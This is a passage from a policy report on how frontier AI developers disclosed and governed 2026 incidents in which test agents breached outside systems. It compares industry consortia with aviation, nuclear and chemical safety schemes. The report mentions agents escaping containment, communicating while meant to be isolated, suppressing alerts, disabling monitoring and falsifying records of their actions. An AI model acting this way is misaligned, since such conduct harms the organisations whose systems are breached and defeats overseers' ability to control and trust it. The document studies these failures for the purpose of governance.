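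Early engagement with government should have made this easier. By June, Australia was working with frontier laboratories under memorandums of understanding on AI safety and security, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Whether or not OpenAI had signed one, it had better contacts than a public inbox. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Altman in early September and says that Altman did not mention the break-in. Good relations between senior people do little good if the company's security team doesn't know whom to contact, or if executives decide to put off raising a subject.

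In October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney that the incident should not have happened and that the company's response had fallen short. He said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm if they use the internet unexpectedly. He credited this monitoring with a much faster warning to New South Wales, which heard within 48 hours about another agent's unauthorised access, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). The state's premier had said an agent got into a research database at the state's crime statistics office.

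The New South Wales case is decent evidence of changed conduct, since the state can check the dates. But the change came after a public scandal, and in its account OpenAI does not credit an adviser, a consortium or a testing institute.

A 48-hour reporting rule alone would have cut the total delay in the Medicare case only from about 12 weeks to about 8. OpenAI would have had to write to Services Australia by 14 August, two days after recording the break-in. The remaining eight weeks passed before OpenAI had noticed anything, so only better monitoring could have shortened them.

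### Could one company have warned the others?

Other developers besides OpenAI also failed to contain their agents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Fladgate notes that Google and Meta had also confirmed containment failures by the end of September, and that models had in some cases reached live systems. Developers often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

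Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian committee that the company searched hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face attack. He said the search found no similar cases on Australian sites. The timing suggests that the same search turned up the three breaches. If so, Anthropic needed only nine days from OpenAI's announcement to find and disclose incidents that had begun three months earlier.

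If OpenAI had told the other Forum members in May that its isolated agents had found a way to communicate, and had suggested that they check their own tests, Anthropic might have found the April breach two months sooner and corrected the faulty set-up before running more tests. The warning would have come too late to prevent the breach itself.

The Forum's agreement would probably have allowed such a message, because it covers capabilities of concern that include acting without human control. No public record appears to show whether OpenAI or any other member used the channel for these incidents. The Forum does not publish individual warnings, so outsiders would see nothing even if a member had sent one.

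But a company cannot share a warning that it has not recognised. OpenAI does not seem to have understood in May what its agents' messages meant, and Anthropic seems to have learned of its own breaches only when it searched for them. The main failure was therefore in detection, which a better channel would not have fixed. A tip from an outside researcher might have, which is another argument for letting outsiders post to the Forum.

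Several of the breaches at Anthropic, Google and Meta reportedly occurred in tests run through a single contractor. Such a contractor is better placed than any of its clients to warn about shared faults. If it finds that one client's test environment has an open route to the internet, it can check the other clients' environments the same day. Confidentiality terms might stop it from telling those clients why, so developers could write an exception into their contracts for faults that may affect other clients. A warning from the contractor would be quicker than waiting for one developer to notice the fault, get its lawyers' approval and send a report through the Forum.

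Hugging Face and Services Australia, whose systems the agents entered, do not belong to the Forum, so even a perfect exchange among developers would have left them out. They needed to know that their systems had a flaw and how to fix it, and an agreement that lets members share information only with each other does not ensure that anyone tells them.

### Testing has its own risks

The UK AI Security Institute's July exercise also went wrong when agents acted on the live internet against real people and organisations. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI later said incidents involving the institute and the security laboratory Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face attack.

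Accidents during testing are unsurprising. Testers give models with few safeguards a hard hacking task, so a fault in the surrounding software can let a persistent and unusually dangerous agent onto the internet. Every new organisation that runs such tests adds another place where this can happen, and a small nonprofit or a new government institute may have less practice at containment than the developer.

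This is a weak argument against outside testing, because developers run these tests anyway and the worst known accident of the summer happened inside OpenAI. But it does mean a law requiring independent evaluation should also set containment standards for evaluators and make them report their own incidents. Testers can also avoid some of the danger by simulating the outside world, as UK AISI did with GPT-6 Astra, though a model may notice the simulation.

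### What the companies stopped doing

The incidents led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some training and evaluations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company imposed a two-week pause in August on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

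OpenAI's new precautions soon failed. On 20 September an automatic kill switch did not work, and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand. That month OpenAI said it would pause other training and testing that involved tool use by its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

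These pauses are much stronger evidence of changed conduct than a new policy document, because a delay costs a company money and lets rivals catch up. They followed public incidents and the companies' own discoveries, and as far as outsiders can tell, no consortium, adviser or government institute asked for them.

Outside reviewers benefited more from the summer's events than the other channels did. The August investigation gave OpenAI a model for later work, and both OpenAI and Anthropic brought in embedded evaluators within three months. On 16 September, six days after its late email to Services Australia, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing agents' misbehaviour and promised to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain".

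### California says OpenAI is still hiding things

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September for information it had not volunteered (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In his lawsuit of 16 November, he alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

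Besides alleging deceptive assurances, Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing is a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that interferes with the rights or safety of the community. His office calls the Hugging Face attack one of at least 80 incidents and says it was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. OpenAI replies that it has notified the affected organisations and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. These remain allegations, and the foreseeability argument will depend partly on what OpenAI's staff understood in May.

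The suit also gives some support to the Forum's warning that candour creates legal risk. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cites OpenAI's own October report that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. A lawyer at another laboratory could reasonably conclude that it is safer to publish less. But Bonta also complains about what OpenAI has not disclosed, so saying nothing is also risky. The suit will probably encourage fuller records only if companies believe that courts treat concealment more harshly than admission.

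### Australia's plan for compulsory notice

Australia intends to stop letting companies decide whether to report incidents. On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that frontier developers operating there would have to notify the government "rapidly" of incidents and allow independent evaluation of their models. They would also have to control serious risks, keep their systems secure and publish safety frameworks, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and Australia's AI Safety Institute would test the models.

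The Medicare break-in probably did more to speed up the plan than to inspire it. According to White & Case's *Australian AI Update*, Albanese had already moved away from Australia's mostly voluntary approach in a speech on 15 July. At the time, OpenAI had not found the break-in. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome a reporting law and acknowledged that they could currently choose whether to give notice, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

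The government has not published a draft and plans to introduce the bill in 2027. The bill's effect will depend largely on how it defines an incident. California counts at least 80 at OpenAI, while Axios has reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents went beyond acceptable bounds. A law that covered all of these would overwhelm a new regulator with trivial reports, as the Forum fears. A law limited to unauthorised access to someone else's system would be easier to apply, and would have covered the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents if it also applied to victims abroad.

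Government agencies conducted a rapid review of the break-in and made 18 recommendations, all of which the government has accepted. One is to consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Another is to explore limits on how authorities may use what companies disclose about incidents and vulnerabilities. Without such limits, the new offence could discourage companies from reporting incidents promptly, because officials could use the reports to prosecute them.

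They need not conflict if the protection covers the report but not the conduct it describes. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have told Services Australia about the flaw on 14 August without prosecutors being able to use the report against it. Investigators could still have brought a case using the portal's own logs or documents they had obtained separately. A company that waited four weeks would lose the protection, so companies would have a reason to send the right person a first, incomplete warning sooner.

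## What happened when other dangerous industries tried the same routes?

Since 1976, US aviation has protected safety reports without excusing the conduct they describe, so Australia would not be the first country to do this. The American nuclear and chemical industries have run collective safety schemes since 1979 and 1989. These three industries offer something close to natural experiments, because researchers can compare firms or periods with and without a scheme. The research also measures harm fairly directly, in deaths, accidents and pollution, unlike the studies of financial sandboxes and medicines advice.

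In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) used regulatory documents, incident statistics and case histories to draw four lessons each from aviation and nuclear power, and made recommendations to AI consortia and national regulators. They conclude that voluntary schemes can play an important role in governing frontier AI. But they chose two industries in which consortia had been key to improving safety, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often similar schemes fail. The chemical industry's record is much less encouraging.

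### Aviation: protecting the person who reports

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no channel for warning pilots at TWA.

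The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976, partly because of that crash. A pilot, controller or mechanic who makes or sees a mistake can report it to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone in aviation. NASA removes the names and passes on the lesson. If the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), learns of the mistake some other way, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule. But it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot sent NASA the report within ten days, acted unintentionally and has had no violation in the past five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

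Once individual reports have revealed hazards, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) decides which ones the US airline industry should fix first. It formed in the late 1990s, after a White House commission called for an 80% cut in the rate of fatal accidents within ten years. Airlines, aircraft makers, unions and the FAA study accidents and near misses together, then score possible fixes by how much risk each would remove and how practical it would be. ISHN's *Workplaces can learn from commercial aviation* stresses that involving everyone, including the regulator, helps avoid fixes to one part of the system that cause trouble in another.

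The team also uses a shared database of flight data and safety reports. Before others see the results, the database removes details that would identify an airline. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* describes an agreement that lets the people who run the database work with government accident investigators, but only after an accident in the United States involving a US airline. Airlines probably share more when they know such limits in advance.

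According to the FAA, the fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The agency credits new aircraft and regulations as well as the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). CAST promoted equipment that warns pilots when they are about to fly into a hillside, but a manufacturer was already selling an improved version in 1996, and the FAA made such equipment compulsory for airliners in 2000. Nobody can say how many airlines would have bought it without CAST, the rule, or both.

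The starting point may also make CAST look more effective than it was. Two crashes in 1996 killed 340 people, and the risk would probably have fallen after such a bad year anyway. Fatal airline crashes are so rare that one or two can change the rate a lot. The evidence that CAST made flying safer is plausible and detailed, but with no similar group of airlines outside the scheme to compare against, it does not establish how much of the improvement was due to CAST.

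Good data do not guarantee action either. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found that helicopters and airliners had come close together near the airport more than 15,000 times in just over three years. These incidents were already on record, but the FAA had not acted on them.

### Nuclear power: the worst operator can close the best

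In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. It released little radiation, but the public and regulators turned against the whole industry. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his book about the aftermath *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), because each company that owned reactors depended on the others to avoid another accident. By December 1979 the companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every US nuclear operator joined.

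The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each nuclear plant roughly every two years. Some of its members are engineers on loan from other operators, who can recognize a badly run control room. The team watches the staff at work, tells the managers what to correct and rates the plant. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but shows them to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting. An executive whose plant does badly has to face competitors who know that an accident there could force their own reactors to close.

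*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) draws on Rees and later research to explain the pressure behind this embarrassment. A company must belong to INPO to buy cover from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which plant owners set up and own jointly. INPO's inspections also affect the premium. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also revoke a plant's licence. Trout notes that INPO once got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer removed by passing damaging information to the commission.

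The industry's safety record improved. In 1980 the average US reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the early 2000s it had fewer than one. No commercial US reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, because it worked directly on the operators' habits that contributed to the accident.

But every operator joined at about the same time, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The commission also tightened its own rules after the accident, and a plant earns more money when it shuts down less often. Rees knew INPO unusually well, so his account is good evidence of how it worked but much weaker evidence of how many accidents it prevented.

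INPO has also missed serious faults. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO nor the commission had caught the damage while it developed over several years.

Mutual dependence can lead companies to hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing details about both began to emerge in court. Trout recounts that the two companies suddenly settled under pressure from other plant owners, who wanted to avoid more bad publicity.

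### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies.

In 1989 the industry's main US trade association created Responsible Care and required its members to take part. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no pollution limits. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and chief executives signed the results. One member of the association's board described its approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

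In 2000, King and Lenox published the first large test of the programme's effect on pollution, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using emissions figures that US law required the plants to report. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

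Members of Responsible Care tended to be large, well-known companies that polluted more than expected for their size and type of production. Companies with a pollution problem had more reason to join, because membership offered them advice and some protection from criticism. In the hypothetical safety group described earlier, by contrast, careful firms joined and made the group look better than it was.

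King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, adjusting for size, public visibility and earlier pollution, and found that members improved more slowly. When they instead compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. They therefore found no benefit from the programme, but could not establish that it made members worse.

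The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over those years, so the trade association could point to a real improvement. But non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped indirectly by drawing critics' attention to companies outside it.

### Two later studies, one on pollution and one on accidents

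One weakness of the comparison with non-members is that companies may have joined because they expected trouble cutting pollution, and would then have improved slowly with or without the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to solve this in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* with an instrumental variable, which affects whether a company joins but has no direct effect on the measured outcome.

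The study used the characteristics of a company's other plants to estimate the effect of membership in Responsible Care. Suppose officials in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, although nothing in Louisiana has changed. Comparing many such plants with similar plants outside the programme gives a better estimate of the effect of membership.

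Membership did not reduce pollution. In an early version of the study, the average member plant did no better than comparable non-members, and in some calculations its air pollution was 7% to 9% higher relative to its size. The estimate published in 2013 was that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while the plants in the sample were cutting theirs by about 4% a year.

This method also assumes that companies did not respond to the pressure by moving polluting production between states. If Dow had moved its dirtiest production from New Jersey to Louisiana, for example, pollution in Louisiana would have risen for a reason unrelated to Responsible Care. The researchers tested this assumption statistically, but such tests cannot completely rule out such moves. Still, two research teams using different methods did not find the reduction that the programme promised.

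The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a very different result for accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* covers 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and counts accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Member plants had 1.59 such accidents a year for every 100 plants, compared with 1.12 at other plants.

To separate the programme's effect from the kind of company that joined, the researchers used the share of each company's pollution that consisted of hazardous air pollutants as an instrument. Federal law already required companies to cut these pollutants, which made joining cheaper for those that emitted a lot of them. The equipment that cleans a plant's exhaust should not directly prevent falls or explosions. Using this method, the researchers estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents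 a year for every 100 member plants, a fall of 69%.

That effect is large, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. The result was significant only at the 10% level, which means that if the programme did nothing, chance would still produce a result at least as strong about one time in ten. The researchers found no significant effect on fatal accidents. Their model also implies that member plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 without the programme, which is hard to believe because it is nearly four times the rate at non-member plants. When they matched member plants with similar non-member plants, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

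Even so, the two results need not conflict. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out that preventing an accident saves a company compensation and insurance costs, and often takes little more than closer attention from managers. Cutting pollution may require expensive new equipment, and the law did not penalise pollution from every chemical in the data. If they are right, a voluntary programme mostly helps companies do what is already in their financial interest. A consortium of AI developers might then be good at preventing embarrassing break-ins, which lose its members money and trust, but poor at delaying the release of a profitable model.

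### Did outside certification help?

After King and Lenox reported their findings, the trade association said it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added third-party security checks, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In 2005 the association made outside certification compulsory for members.

*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, compared the change in members' accidents after 2005 with the change at other companies. It used records from 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically significant effect. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that certified auditors would transform AI safety, particularly if they check only that a company has a procedure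 and follows it.

Responsible Care seems to have been better at protecting the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to other companies after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry created its self-regulatory body. Investors' new confidence may have been justified if members really did have fewer accidents. But King and Lenox warn that a trade association can protect its members by changing what people think of the industry without fixing the underlying problem.

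### How frontier AI compares

These cases suggest five conditions that help a collective scheme work. None is decisive by itself, and three industries are too few to show precisely how much each one matters.

| Condition | Aviation | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms | A limited number of airlines and aircraft makers | A few dozen operators | 160 members among about 1,500 firms | Six members in the main consortium, but important rivals outside it |
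| Shared losses | Frightened passengers may avoid every airline | Shared reputation and a jointly owned insurer | Shared reputation | Shared reputation |
| Measurable accidents | Deaths per flight | Shutdowns and equipment failures | Compulsory reports of emissions and serious accidents | No agreed count |
| A body that can punish | The FAA | INPO, through the insurer and regulator | The trade association could expel members but had not done so by 2000 | No consortium with penalties |
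| A regulator in reserve | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it did not enforce the codes | In the EU and partly in California; no federal licensing in the US |

Frontier AI most resembles nuclear power in having few firms. Six companies can meet together and notice when one of them contributes nothing. But the Frontier Model Forum leaves out xAI and the Chinese developers, whereas the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations includes every US nuclear operator. A single company outside the Forum could therefore cause an accident that damages everyone.

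A shared reputation helps to start a scheme but does not ensure that it works. Chemical companies' reputations suffered from one another's accidents, yet the code they produced failed to cut pollution. Shared financial liability also has a mixed record. Trout explains that from 1975 US nuclear operators had to help pay for a major accident at any operator's plant, but payment was due only after the accident. They did not create a body to police one another until after Three Mile Island.

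Trout would therefore require AI developers to insure themselves against catastrophes, preferably through an insurer they own together. Suppose six developers each pay such an insurer $200 million a year, and its inspectors find that one of them barely monitors its AI agents. The insurer could raise that company's premium to $350 million until it improved. The other five would support the increase, since they would share the cost of an accident.

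This idea is promising because it would give competitors a reason to look for one another's failures. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though he says it did not fund his research. He estimates that commercial insurance can cover at most about $20 billion, far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that Amodei fears. Insurance can also make companies less careful. Nuclear operators already had liability cover, from a different insurer, when the reactor at Three Mile Island failed.

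Frontier AI is weakest on measurement. Researchers could test Responsible Care only because the law required every large plant to report its emissions, whether or not it had joined the program. King and Lenox doubted that they could have done similar work in many other industries. Outsiders have no comparable data for frontier AI, where developers do not share a definition of an incident.

A count would also need a measure of activity. If a developer's agents caused 10 break-ins during a million hours of work and 20 during four million hours the next year, the total would double but the rate would halve. Without the hours, a developer that had become safer would look more dangerous. Aviation avoids this by counting flights as well as deaths.

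The case for punishing members is good but not overwhelming. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, identifies three common problems with self-regulation: bad performers join to improve their image, members promise more than they do, and others enjoy the benefits without contributing. Expulsion or a fine could discourage all three. Responsible Care lacked credible penalties and does not seem to have cut pollution. It may still have reduced accidents, probably because members gained from having fewer of them.

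A consortium can leave penalties to a regulator. According to King and Lenox, INPO twice revealed its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox call for "informed outsiders" who can check members' performance, and they point out that competition law limits how far a trade association can punish competing firms. The planned AI standards authority has no penalty like FINRA's expulsion of brokers and no agreement to report serious failures to a regulator.

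An outside certifier might fill part of the gap. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four ways of governing AI models in use and rates self-regulation without an independent certifier the weakest. This rating is a judgement rather than a measured effect, and the paper says accredited laboratories or independent auditors could improve self-regulation. The chemical industry's experience after 2005 suggests that certification without penalties may have limited effect.

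A regulator can back up a consortium only if it is willing to use what the consortium finds. Chemical companies also had regulators, but Responsible Care did not rely on them to enforce its codes. The EU and California can now penalise frontier developers, but neither has an arrangement with the Forum like the one that let INPO share its findings with the nuclear regulator.

### Where the comparison breaks down

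US nuclear operators in 1979 mostly sold electricity to customers who could not switch suppliers, so they could share better ways of running a reactor without losing business. Airlines compete hard, but few passengers choose an airline for its cockpit procedures. AI developers, by contrast, compete over the same abilities that the most important warnings would describe. RAND, a research organisation, studied seven US security regimes, including those for nuclear power and chemicals, and warned that competitive pressure raises doubts about self-regulation in frontier AI.

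AI also changes much faster than nuclear power. A reactor may run for 40 years, so a lesson from one plant stays useful to others for decades, and an inspection every two years can keep up with most changes. A frontier model may have a successor within months. An AI version of INPO would need inspectors present most of the time, which is closer to what METR does at Anthropic than to a periodic visit.

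*Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* proposes a group like CAST in which AI companies, regulators and academics would work on safety before something goes wrong. Such a group could study the flaws in test environments that let agents escape, because these are ordinary engineering faults with clear fixes. Jailbreaks are harder to deal with than fixed hazards like mountains, because attackers read about new defences and change their methods. AI agents can also falsify records of what they did, as some did during the Hugging Face attack.

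Aviation's protection for people who report mistakes would be easier to copy. An engineer at an AI company could tell a neutral body about a switched-off monitor or an unexplained connection, and that body would remove the names and warn every developer. The engineer would need protection from the employer as well as the government. Excluding accidents and crimes, as aviation does, would keep the scheme from protecting serious wrongdoing.

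The other industries also learned from disasters that did limited harm. Bhopal killed thousands of people but did not threaten other continents, and Three Mile Island caused great alarm but released little radiation. The Hugging Face attack may turn out to be a similarly mild warning for AI. Nuclear operators set up INPO within nine months of Three Mile Island, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hope to launch their standards authority about as soon after the attack. But the nuclear operators already answered to a federal agency that could close their plants.
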